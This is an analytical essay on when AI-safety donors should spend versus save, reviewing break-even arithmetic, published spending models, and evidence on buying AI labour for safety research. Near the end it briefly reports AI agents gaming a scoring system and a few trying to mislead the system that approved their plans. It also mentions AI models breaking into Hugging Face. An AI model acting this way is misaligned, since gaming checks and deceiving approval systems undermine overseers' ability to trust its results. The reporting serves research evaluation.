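Giving now also creates more giving opportunities one to five years from now. A new organisation has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, build trust among its staff and earn a reputation outside. Funders also learn by giving, since grants made now give them more past decisions to examine and more chances to change course. Carol N thinks this learning and the growth of new organisations both take calendar time. She doubts that donors can move quickly from small sums to enormous ones, a jump she associates with MacKenzie Scott.

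The crowding-out argument strengthens this one. If $1 trillion a year is coming, organisations that can use money well will be scarcer than money. In Carol N's example, a donor who waits adds about 1 per cent to the later pool. Giving $1 billion now would do better if the early grants made everyone else's later spending more than 1 per cent more effective. That comparison holds even if impact is not proportional to a donor's share of funding.

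A billion dollars might well pass that test if spent on training grantmakers, evaluating past grants and starting organisations in neglected areas, but might not if spread over ordinary projects. The threshold also depends on the size of the later pool. If the donor still had $10 billion to add but other donors had only $100 billion, early grants would need to make those donors' spending 10 per cent more effective. New donors would also have to use what the early donors had built, and some will prefer their own staff and ideas.

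MacAskill's best reply is that a donor can spend now and still save for the crunch time. He already favours spending on preparation, and he would fund today's good opportunities, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. So the disagreement is partly about how many such opportunities there are.

Carol N thinks there are many more ways to spend money now. She names the 2026 election, on which she expects others to spend $20 billion, and a $100 million grant to Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals budgets to hand out. She also suggests buying Hampshire College, a small liberal arts college in Massachusetts, and jokes that she has spent a few hundred million dollars in five seconds.

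The joke makes a fair point about how easily donors can spend money, but it does not show that these purchases would do more good than later ones. Manifund also has an interest in donors giving through it. In their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson discussed the danger that overspending attracts grifters or distorts the field. If that happened now, it could damage the organisations that later donors would rely on.

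### Projects that money cannot hurry

The argument for early spending that supporters of a reserve accept most readily is that some preparations take a long time. Cotra herself gave the examples of stockpiling protective equipment and making the public familiar with a treaty.

Credibility with policymakers is a clear example. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a group of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking what had happened, who had warned them and how often similar things had occurred. In *AI #181* Mowshowitz called the questions very good, but said that some key technical ones were missing because the members did not know to ask them, and that people who understood the subject had a duty to inform them. A grant made that week could have paid for an excellent briefing, but not for the earlier briefings that would have led a congressional office to trust its author.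 AI systems that write briefings in minutes would not speed up building that trust much, and might slow it down if offices received hundreds of briefings.

Physical preparation has different limits. Factories that make protective equipment need machinery, materials and trained staff, and in a pandemic every buyer wants the same things at once. In the comments under Carol N's post, Denkenberger added the less familiar examples of growing plants in simulations of the cold and dim light that might follow a nuclear war, and building small pilot factories to test production processes before scaling them up. He wants this work done well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI gets close.

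Suppose a crop trial takes one growing season and a site can run one a year. A donor who starts in 2026 could complete four rounds before a window that opens in 2030. A donor who waits for the window would complete one round if it lasts twelve months. A larger budget would pay for more plots side by side, but none could build on the results of another. MacAskill's worry is about losing this kind of step-by-step learning.

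An agreement between the United States and China involves several such steps. Neither government is likely to slow down unless it can check that the other has done so. Engineers first have to design ways to verify what a data centre is doing, test them on real hardware and find out how to defeat them. Officials on both sides then have to trust the results. *AI #181* describes a programme for this work that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in August 2026. It includes shared testing hardware, prize competitions with philanthropic funding, and a fully verifiable data centre. The institute also asks the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

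Some of the early work already exists. The start-up Attestable claims it can prove mathematically that an approved model generated a particular output, without revealing the model. It reports a speed of 85 tokens (word fragments) per second on a single Nvidia chip, using a small Meta model designed to run locally. Even if the claim holds up, a proof about one computation does not rule out other computations elsewhere, so an agreement would also need other checks. Donors who wait until crunch time to fund such work would probably be paying for prototypes when negotiators needed finished equipment.

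Savers can again reply that a donor can pay for these things now and keep the rest in reserve. This is a good reply, because lead times help a donor decide what to buy early, but are much less useful for deciding how much to spend. Briefings, crop trials and prototype verification equipment cost little compared with a budget of $10 billion. A verifiable data centre or a national stockpile could cost far more, but governments might pay for much of either. A donor could accept every example here and still hold back most of their money. To justify spending 30 to 50 per cent early, the donor also needs to believe that late money will face heavy crowding out, or that today's good opportunities can absorb billions.

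Buying early makes sense when factories could not deliver in time at any price. Higher prices during the window are not enough reason on their own. If protective equipment tripled in price but the donor's money grew tenfold, the donor could buy more than three times as much by waiting.

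## What models of spending over time say about a reserve

Several writers have modelled mathematically when to spend money on AI safety. They recommend spending between a few per cent and about a third of the money each year, and they differ mostly because they make different guesses about a few inputs. A simple break-even condition makes these guesses easier to compare.

### A break-even condition

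The condition is an original simplification and does not come from any of the published models. Count the good done by a dollar given today as 1. A dollar saved for crunch time is then worth

g × [r·d·e + (1 − r·d)·s]

and a donor should save one more dollar if the result is above 1. The letters have these meanings:

- g is the number of times over that the money grows before the window opens.
- r is the chance that the donor recognises the window in time.
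- d is the share of the reserve that the donor can then spend before the window closes.
- e is the good done by a dollar spent in the window, relative to a dollar given today.
- s is the good done by a dollar left over afterwards, on the same scale.

The product r·d is the share of the reserve that the donor can expect to spend in time. The earlier test was whether investment growth times the value of later money exceeds 1, and this version splits the value of later money into its parts.

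Suppose the reserve triples in value, the donor has a 60 per cent chance of spotting the window, and a donor who spots it can spend half the reserve in time. On average, the donor then spends 30 per cent of the reserve in the window. If a dollar spent then does as much good as a dollar given today and leftover money is worthless, each dollar saved is worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 dollars given today, so the donor should give now. If leftover money instead keeps a fifth of its value, each dollar saved is worth 3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 1.32 dollars given today, so the donor should save.

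| Case | g | r·d | e | s | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money triples, leftovers worthless | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Money triples, leftovers keep a fifth of their value | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.32 |
| Tenfold growth, heavy crowding out, leftovers worthless | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tenfold growth, heavy crowding out, leftovers keep a fifth | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.70 |
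| Tenfold growth, crowding out hits leftovers too | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| No growth, late dollars four times as useful | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 1.20 |

The rows with tenfold growth show how crowding out can cancel the gains from a very good investment. The 1.70 in the fourth row is a weaker reason to save than it appears, because 1.4 of it comes from money that misses the window. The flood of new donations that makes late dollars less useful would probably make leftover dollars less useful too, and the fifth row models that case.

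Estimating each letter separately and multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer, because the letters are correlated. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI booms, money grows twentyfold, and crowding out cuts e to 0.1. In the other, money only doubles and e stays at 1. The average growth is 11 and the average e is 0.55, so with r·d at 0.3 and worthless leftovers, multiplying the averages values a saved dollar at about 1.8. But g × e is 2 in both futures, so a saved dollar is worth 0.6.

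The condition also applies only to the next dollar. A donor who gets 1.32 for the first million saved may get less than 1 for the tenth billion, because e falls as the reserve grows.

### What each side disputes

Ajeya Cotra's case depends on a high e. Assuming no growth and that leftover money is worthless, e would have to be above about 3.3 if a foundation could expect to spend the illustrative 30 per cent of its reserve in time. At 60 per cent, e would only have to be above about 1.7, so slow spending by a foundation would weaken her plan a great deal.

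In their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson argue for a high g and an s well above zero. With tenfold growth, e at 1 and s at 0.2, a saved dollar is worth 4.4. They also worry about value drift, which would lower both e and s.

Carol N mainly disputes e. Under her rule that impact follows a donor's share of all funding, her example of $1 billion growing to $10 billion implies an e of about 0.002. Her doubts about scaling up giving quickly would also lower d. If early grants build organisations, as she argues, a dollar given today is worth more, which lowers both e and s because they are measured relative to that dollar.

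Zvi Mowshowitz thinks both e and s are close to zero. If e were 0.01 and leftover money were worthless, the reserve would have to grow more than 330-fold to make waiting worthwhile.

Nobody in the dispute has published a figure for r or d, and the 0.6 and 0.5 above are placeholders. Both r and d matter as much as investment returns do. In the first row of the table, increasing d from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the result from 0.9 to 1.08.

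### Dickens's model of 2021

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) models all AI safety donors as one fund that decides once a decade how much to spend. The time until AGI arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain, and Dickens gives each a log-normal distribution. These distributions have long tails, so AGI might plausibly take ten times as long to arrive as the central estimate.

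In one model, humanity survives if donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and the fund earns a benefit equal to the logarithm of its remaining money. Otherwise, humanity goes extinct and the benefit is zero. A computer searches for the spending plan over two centuries with the highest expected benefit. Spending early protects against an early AGI, but waiting lets the money grow, which pays for more research in total and leaves more at the end.

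If the median AGI date is around 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3 per cent of capital a year. If the median is a century away, donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent a year. If it is only ten years away, they spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that if AGI still hasn't come. Even with the shortest timeline, donors have at least half of the money unspent after ten years.

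This depends heavily on how much leftover money is worth. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value. Shorter timelines still meant faster spending, but the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions all of the money. He changed the assumption because he thought it made the question trivial. In the break-even condition, this change raises s from zero to a positive value, which strengthens the case for saving.

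Dickens's model also assumes that money turns into research instantly, which makes waiting look better because late projects need no lead time. Its assumption that donors get no warning makes waiting look worse, because they can't time their spending. After a reader asked what would happen if skilled people were scarcer than money, Dickens tried a version with a 20 per cent yearly return on building up the workforce and a median AGI date of 2050. The best plan in that version was to do nothing except recruit and train until 2050.

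He asked whether short timelines mean faster spending and answered, "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." The exercise does show that the common intuition still holds after accounting for compound growth.

### Cook and Corlouer's model of 2022

Cook and Corlouer built a much more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled safety researchers. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or policy.

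The model tracks three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. With x as yearly spending on research and z as yearly spending on influence, and with their best guesses filled in, the equations are roughly:

- dM/dt = (rate of return) × M − x − z
- dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- dI/dt = c × z^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget adds only 23 per cent to that year's new research, and doubling the influence budget adds only 15 per cent to that year's new influence. The last term in each of the lower two equations represents decay. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because companies where the funder has friends may fall behind.

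The factor I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for those who already have some. The factor c falls over time as other groups compete for the same influence. Cook and Corlouer guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence as in 2015, and that eventually it would buy 2 per cent as much.

The two stocks then combine into one number for preparedness, P. Research counts for somewhat more than influence, and neither can fully replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

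Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(P − P₀)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, P₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and k sets how steep the curve is. Extra work helps a lot near P₀ but little far below it, or far above it, where the problem is already nearly solved. The funder tries to maximise utility, which the paper defines as the chance of success in each possible year of AGI's arrival, weighted by the probability of arrival in that year and discounted by 2 per cent a year for the risk of other catastrophes.

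Optimal control, the mathematics engineers use for problems such as steering a rocket on limited fuel, can be used to choose a whole path of spending. It assigns a value at every moment to one more unit of money, research and influence. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research does as much good as the last dollar spent on influence or a dollar kept for later. Cook and Corlouer solve the equations numerically and warn that the method may miss the best path.

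They also require the funder to spend all its money by the end of the period and give leftover money no value after AGI, which they acknowledge as a limitation. For a donor who agrees with MacAskill that there will still be many good ways to give after AGI, the model leans towards spending because it starts with s at zero.

### What they found

The optimal spending rate for 2022 to 2030 varied between about 5 and 35 per cent of capital a year. The table gives the approximate average for each combination of median AGI date and difficulty. Difficulty depends mostly on the assumed chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which was 25, 10 or 4 per cent.

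| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The gain from choosing the right spending rate varies by scenario. In the medium case with a 2030 median, the optimal path did 39 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent a year. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it did less than 2 per cent better, so a funder with that outlook loses little by choosing the wrong rate.

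If we ignore investment growth, MacAskill's 2026 figure implies yearly spending of about 1.5 per cent of the remaining money, and Manifund's implies roughly 10 to 18 per cent. MacAskill's rate is below every rate in the table, while Manifund's is close to those in the 2040 column and well below those in the 2030 column.

Much of this comes from diminishing returns within each year. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on research for ten years. With an exponent of 0.3, that produces about five times as much research as spending the whole $1 billion in a single year. If the funder waits and the money grows tenfold, spending the $10 billion in one year still produces only two-fifths as much research as spending steadily. Waiting would break even only if the money grew about 215-fold, beyond even the hundredfold growth that MacAskill and Davidson think plausible.

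A sensible funder would choose something between those extremes, because the same exponent makes the first dollars spent in the window very productive, so some reserve is always worth having. But the example shows that a supporter of a large reserve has to argue that the exponent will be much closer to 1 during the window than it is now. MacAskill and Davidson in effect argue this when they claim that AI workers remove the hiring bottleneck.

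In Cook and Corlouer's model, the optimal share to spend each year fell when they assumed lower investment growth. A funder who expects to be much richer later can afford to spend more of today's money, because the later money will face steeply diminishing returns.

Saving while expecting AGI soon was only occasionally right. It required a low current chance of success that would rise steeply after an achievable amount of work, a low discount rate, and influence that was either unimportant or unlikely to become much more expensive. Someone who thinks the problem is nearly hopeless on today's budget, but solvable on a much larger one, might believe these conditions hold.

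The 5 to 35 per cent range comes from using single best guesses for the inputs. A month after publication, Cook and Corlouer added a version that drew nearly all the inputs from ranges. In that version, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are still above the 3 per cent or less that they thought the field was spending, but the case for very fast spending looks weaker when the model includes uncertainty.

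Another model in their appendix is closer to the present debate. The funder builds up things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and later converts them into work that is useful at once but soon loses its value, which they call "crunching". With a 2040 or 2050 median, the funder should crunch no more than about 3 per cent of its capacity a year, and with a 2030 median, 5 to 10 per cent. This supports holding a reserve, but mostly of working capacity, which someone has to pay to build.

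Oddly, the heaviest crunching began after the single most likely date for AGI, and a commenter asked whether this meant the model was wrong. Cook and Corlouer say this happened because capacity was still growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. They concede that their distribution gives the next few years very little probability, and that one giving those years more would raise early spending.

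### The fire alarm

None of the rates in the table accounts for a warning, which Cook and Corlouer model separately as a fire alarm. Their summary describes a funder who wants to spend everything that remains, but their equations allow only a fraction to be spent in time. Their best guess for that fraction is 10 per cent, because the funder may doubt the alarm, be unable to sell assets quickly, or be slow to complete transactions. The fraction plays the same role as r·d, which has an illustrative value of 30 per cent. Using 10 per cent instead lowers the first row of the break-even table from 0.9 to 0.3.

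The money then goes out at a constant rate until AGI arrives. The six-month alarm, with 10 per cent of the money spent, produced 36 per cent more utility than no alarm, and the one-year alarm, with 20 per cent spent, produced 56 per cent more. These increases are proportional, so if the starting point is the 0.317 reported for the default inputs, utility would rise to about 0.43 and 0.49.

The alarm also raised the optimal rate of spending before it sounded, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected. They suspect the alarm works like having more money at the start. In the model, a richer funder spends a larger share early because it can already reach the steep middle of the S-curve, while a poorer funder saves until it can.

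As a made-up example, suppose the current level of preparedness gives a 10 per cent chance of success, and early work would raise that to 23 per cent, a gain of 13 points. If the funder also expects last-minute spending to add as much preparedness as the early work does, that spending alone would bring the chance to 23 per cent, and the early work would then raise it to 45 per cent, a gain of 22 points. Early and late money each make the other more valuable as long as the funder is on the lower half of the curve. For a funder who already expects to succeed, late money makes early work less valuable.

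In the model, early research also makes the funder more productive during the alarm period. Doubling the stock of research beforehand raises the funder's rate of research production by 23 per cent.

It isn't clear how far to trust this result, because a later one points the opposite way. Their later version had uncertain inputs and allowed for spending after an alarm, and in the note on it they expected that leaving out such spending would have raised the optimal rate. The direction probably depends on the inputs, since the two results use different assumptions about how useful late money is, and an alarm gives the funder reasons both to keep money and to spend it.

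### Trammell's criticisms

The most substantial criticism in the comments came from Phil Trammell, whose research on patient philanthropy Cook and Corlouer cite. Trammell said he had only skimmed the post. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone allocating the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

His example was that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, seems to depend on the unit of money. This happens because Cook and Corlouer use an exponent of 0.3 for research before the alarm and 0.05 for research after it. Spending 10 per cent of their default $4 billion budget over half a year is a rate of $800 million a year. In millions, 800^0.05 is about a fifth of 800^0.3, so spending after the alarm looks much less productive. In billions, 0.8^0.05 is slightly more than 0.8^0.3,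 so it looks slightly more productive. The amount of money is the same in both cases, so the comparison means nothing until someone fixes this dependence on the unit.

Cook replied that the problem does not affect the 5 to 35 per cent range, because the main results assume no spending after an alarm. He added that the model uses units of millions, where the lower exponent at least works in the intended direction. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later period's term by a constant, so that the comparison would not depend on the unit. In a later comment he called the implementation "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results with a corrected approach. The 36 and 56 per cent figures come from the part that needs correcting, so they are not a sound basis for deciding the size of a reserve.

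Trammell's other objection was to the model's assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will react, which makes the problem a game, and games become unmanageable as modellers add detail. He had used a simple game in his own work and thought this partly explained why his conclusions differed. For example, a donor who expects others to fund this year's best projects will find saving more attractive than in a one-funder model, but if every donor thinks this way, the projects go unfunded.

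Cook called this a fair point. He said the project had started with funding for s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), which had more or less one large funder. He still thought the assumption worked well enough for AI risk as a whole, because the people funding it share a goal. That was easier to believe in 2022 than it is now, because newly rich donors from OpenAI and Anthropic are arriving with their own aims.

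Another commenter was sure that lowering the bar for grants that much would be a terrible idea, and so suspected an error in the model. Good projects might run out, or extravagant spending might damage the field's reputation. The model can't represent either possibility because it assumes that more spending always helps a little.

### Which inputs are out of date

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook estimated their values and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more. Several of his estimates now look wrong.

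- The starting money was $4 billion, or roughly 15 per cent of the $32.3 billion that effective altruist donors were thought to hold. More than half of that larger sum was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed with FTX a few weeks later. Applying the same 15 per cent to Alexander Berger's rough estimate of $400 billion would give $60 billion.
- Growth came from the existing pool of money, at 20 per cent a year falling towards 8.5 per cent. Cook and Corlouer noted that this fits badly if most growth comes from new donors. They tried a steady inflow of new funders and doubted that it would change the advice, but they were not imagining a pool on the scale of 2026.
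- The public forecast they cited in October 2022 had a median AGI date of 2040. A donor with a seven-year median today is nearer to their 2030 column, which was eight years away when they wrote.
- The exponent of 0.05 for research after the alarm means that ten times the money produces only 12 per cent more research. Their reasoning was that only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, could do useful work by then.

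The last of these matters most for a reserve, because it nearly assumes that Cotra is wrong about AI labour. Cook and Corlouer did mention that anyone who expects highly capable AI tools before AGI could raise the returns during the alarm.

Updating the model with a larger budget weakens the case for saving. When Cook and Corlouer gave their funder ten times as much money, the optimal spending rate rose sharply, while utility only roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.67.

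### Newer models

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, asks how quickly he should empty his own donor-advised fund. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, by which he means roughly the point when AI transforms everything. Early gifts can have compounding effects, while late gifts benefit from better information. He doesn't know which matters more, so he would like to give equal amounts each year until the singularity.

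It is hard to decide how fast to give because the date of the singularity is unknown. If it is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, the model splits the money in half and spreads one half over five years and the other over ten. Giving is then 15 per cent of the total each year for five years and 5 per cent a year after that. If the singularity comes in five years, a quarter of the money is left unspent and becomes useless. With a full probability distribution over dates and a median of seven years, the model puts giving at around 20 per cent of starting wealth a year at first and less later.

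That is four times the highest rate in his 2021 model. He no longer assigns value to leftover money, so s is back to zero, and he leaves out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, objected to leaving out returns and thought funds betting on AI could reasonably expect 50 to 100 per cent a year. Dickens generally assumes 5 per cent after inflation. Over seven years, those rates would multiply the money by about 1.4 at 5 per cent, 17 at 50 per cent and 128 at 100 per cent, so their guesses at g differ by a factor of at least twelve.

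Dickens defends the low figure by arguing that a strong record over three to five years is, if anything, weak evidence of poor future returns, because everyone else has seen the record too. Research on past stock prices has found such reversals. OscarD thought it a mistake to rely on these base rates if an intelligence explosion would turn AI and its suppliers into most of the world's capital. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, said his own giving depends heavily on his expectation that others will donate more later, which the model also leaves out.

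Two models from October 2026 deal with a similar problem for AI companies, which have to divide computing power between safety and other uses as their systems improve. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the largest constant share for safety that stays within the baseline budget is about 15 per cent, and it cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. A schedule that starts with more than a third of compute on safety and then tapers off does much better on the same budget. Early safety work takes less away from customers, because the company has less computing power and weaker models at that point, and it protects almost the whole dangerous period.

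The other model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), allows for the savers' main argument, that stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Knowledge gained later also has less time to go out of date. Delaying a pause for safety research is still worthwhile only if the extra protection afterwards outweighs the protection lost in the meantime and any change in the danger during the pause.

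Neither model is about donors, and a company's computing power, unlike a donor's money, can't earn interest in an account. But donors also lose protection by waiting, and the break-even condition leaves this out. A grant that makes AI safer in 2027 also reduces the risk in 2028 and 2029, while money in a reserve protects nobody until the donor spends it.

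## Buying AI labour and compute during the window

Most of a crunch-time reserve would pay for AI labour, so the plan depends on somebody being willing to sell it. Ajeya Cotra thinks the leading company might keep its best system to itself, or charge more than a foundation can pay because it would rather use the computing power to build its next system. The AI also has to be good at safety research, and two studies from summer 2026 tested the same model on this and got very different results.

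### Whether companies will sell their best model

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of an AI race, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets so far ahead that it can keep its strongest systems for internal use and sell products only slightly better than its competitors'. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a real company with a large lead might do the same, giving up short-term profit for a chance at superintelligence. Its investors would have reason to object, because they want earnings.

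She doesn't expect this at the start of crunch time. She thinks that when AI is just beginning to automate AI research, the top few companies will probably be within about a month of each other, or each will lead in a different skill. None of them seems to have much protection against competitors, so basic economics suggests they will have to sell their best work to keep customers. The market also looked this way when she spoke in late 2025. In that case, a donor needs only one company near the front to sell.

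She thinks the gaps may start to grow later in the window. A company that is a month behind stays the same percentage behind if every company grows at the same steady rate, but it falls further behind if growth speeds up as AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before runaway growth. If the leader has 12 months left and its rival has 13, the leader is 8 per cent ahead. Six months later it is 17 per cent ahead, and when it has one month left it is twice as capable. A donor who could buy only the rival's model would lose little at first and a great deal by the end, which is a reason to spend early in the window.

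The 2026 releases mostly fit Cotra's picture of open sale, with short delays. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for selected cybersecurity partners only. About two weeks later, it opened the model to paying developers and businesses worldwide, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra similarly that month, starting with a limited set of organisations and promising paying users access over the following days.

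Two weeks is a small part of a twelve-month window, but the conditions on early access could cause a donor more trouble. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations in its early programme, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it. Under terms like these, a foundation could not buy a large block of AI labour and divide it among its grantees. Each grantee would have to pass the vetting itself, so a donor would need to start the paperwork before the window opened.

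OpenAI's work on mathematics is a better test of the first obstacle, because the model is not for sale. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an internal model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a $1 million prize. About 88 hours later it had a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as crediting a "step change in performance" of the model. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working to release that model responsibly but had given no date.

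So outsiders had already waited at least five weeks for a model that OpenAI was using, or about a tenth of a twelve-month window. Willison also gives a rough idea of what a model like this is worth. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with models that anyone could buy before their breakthrough on 15 August. The comparison with 88 hours is imperfect because OpenAI began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether its model had trained on his work.

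OpenAI published the results, so outsiders benefited without having access to the model. But OpenAI chose the roughly 4,000 problems, and nobody outside could use the same model for biodefence. It is also holding back some of the output, including a 1,147-page proof on another prize problem. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with that proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reported that an advisory group of mathematicians has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that scientists cannot use. Donors with no interest in mathematics have the same reason to object.

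### Prices and the supply of chips

Companies charge for AI labour by the token. Argon's introductory price is $2 per million tokens a customer sends and $10 per million the model generates. Digital Trends calls this surprisingly aggressive, but Business Today reports that Google will later double both prices, to $4 and $20.

Reports of what frontier research costs differ much more. The Free Press Journal says the new mathematical results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, and it expects this to change the economics of research. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts this with the Navier–Stokes work, which used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, doubts the low figures, saying in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted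 hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt are unverified until others can run the model.

The three-hour average also seems to cover only the results OpenAI published, which fall into 372 groups. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, that would be about 32 hours per published group. That is still little time for research, but a donor should budget for the failed attempts too.

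Because of Cotra's second obstacle, none of these prices shows what AI labour will cost in crunch time. A company sells computing time today because customers pay more than it would earn by using the chips itself. If an hour on those chips could bring superintelligence closer, the company might value it at many times the current price. Chip factories could not add much capacity within a few months, so companies would divide a nearly fixed supply between their own research and their customers.

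People disagree about how much compute AI companies would have left to sell. Several companies own large amounts of it, and those that are behind may want the income. But each company will probably keep a larger share for its own research as that research becomes more valuable. Competition would stop a seller from charging far more than its chips are worth to it, but prices would still rise if every seller valued an hour of compute ten times as much as before.

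The purchase can still be worthwhile at a higher price. In the break-even condition, e is the good done by a dollar in the window. A tenfold rise in the price per token divides e by ten, but if each token from the new model were also ten times as useful for safety work, e would stay the same. The risk is that models get much better at AI research, which pushes up the price, without getting much better at the work the donor wants.

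### What AI labour can do for safety research now

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiment.

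Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method and spend about 30 minutes training a small, openly available model on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned. Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores so that a method got zero overall unless it improved on every benchmark, and they disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

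For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but were only partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, which suggests that a lack of expert guidance isn't what limits this kind of work.

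The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model use, so running five of them for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips for training or the systems that checked the work. At that price $1 billion would pay for about a million such searches, but nobody has a million well-measured alignment problems. Spending more on agents would achieve little here until someone built more benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may not have any.

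In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, close to the 72 per cent that the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles Cotra's hope that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. But Anthropic could run the test because it had the unfinished model. An outside donor who bought Sonnet 5's labour would have no unfinished frontier model for it to work on.

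Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same Opus 4.8 a much less well-defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had six days, computing time for experiments and $3,000 of model use per question to write a paper good enough for the conference. The human researchers graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

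The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The problem was their judgement, as they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

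Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Opus 4.8 did well when a program could score each attempt and badly when it had to decide what was worth trying. Donors who bought its labour today would get the most from problems that already have a good test. That makes building tests a sensible use of early money, because they would still be useful if donors later spent a reserve on much stronger agents.

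### Paying to check the work

More AI labour also means more results to check. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent) of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but a few had tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

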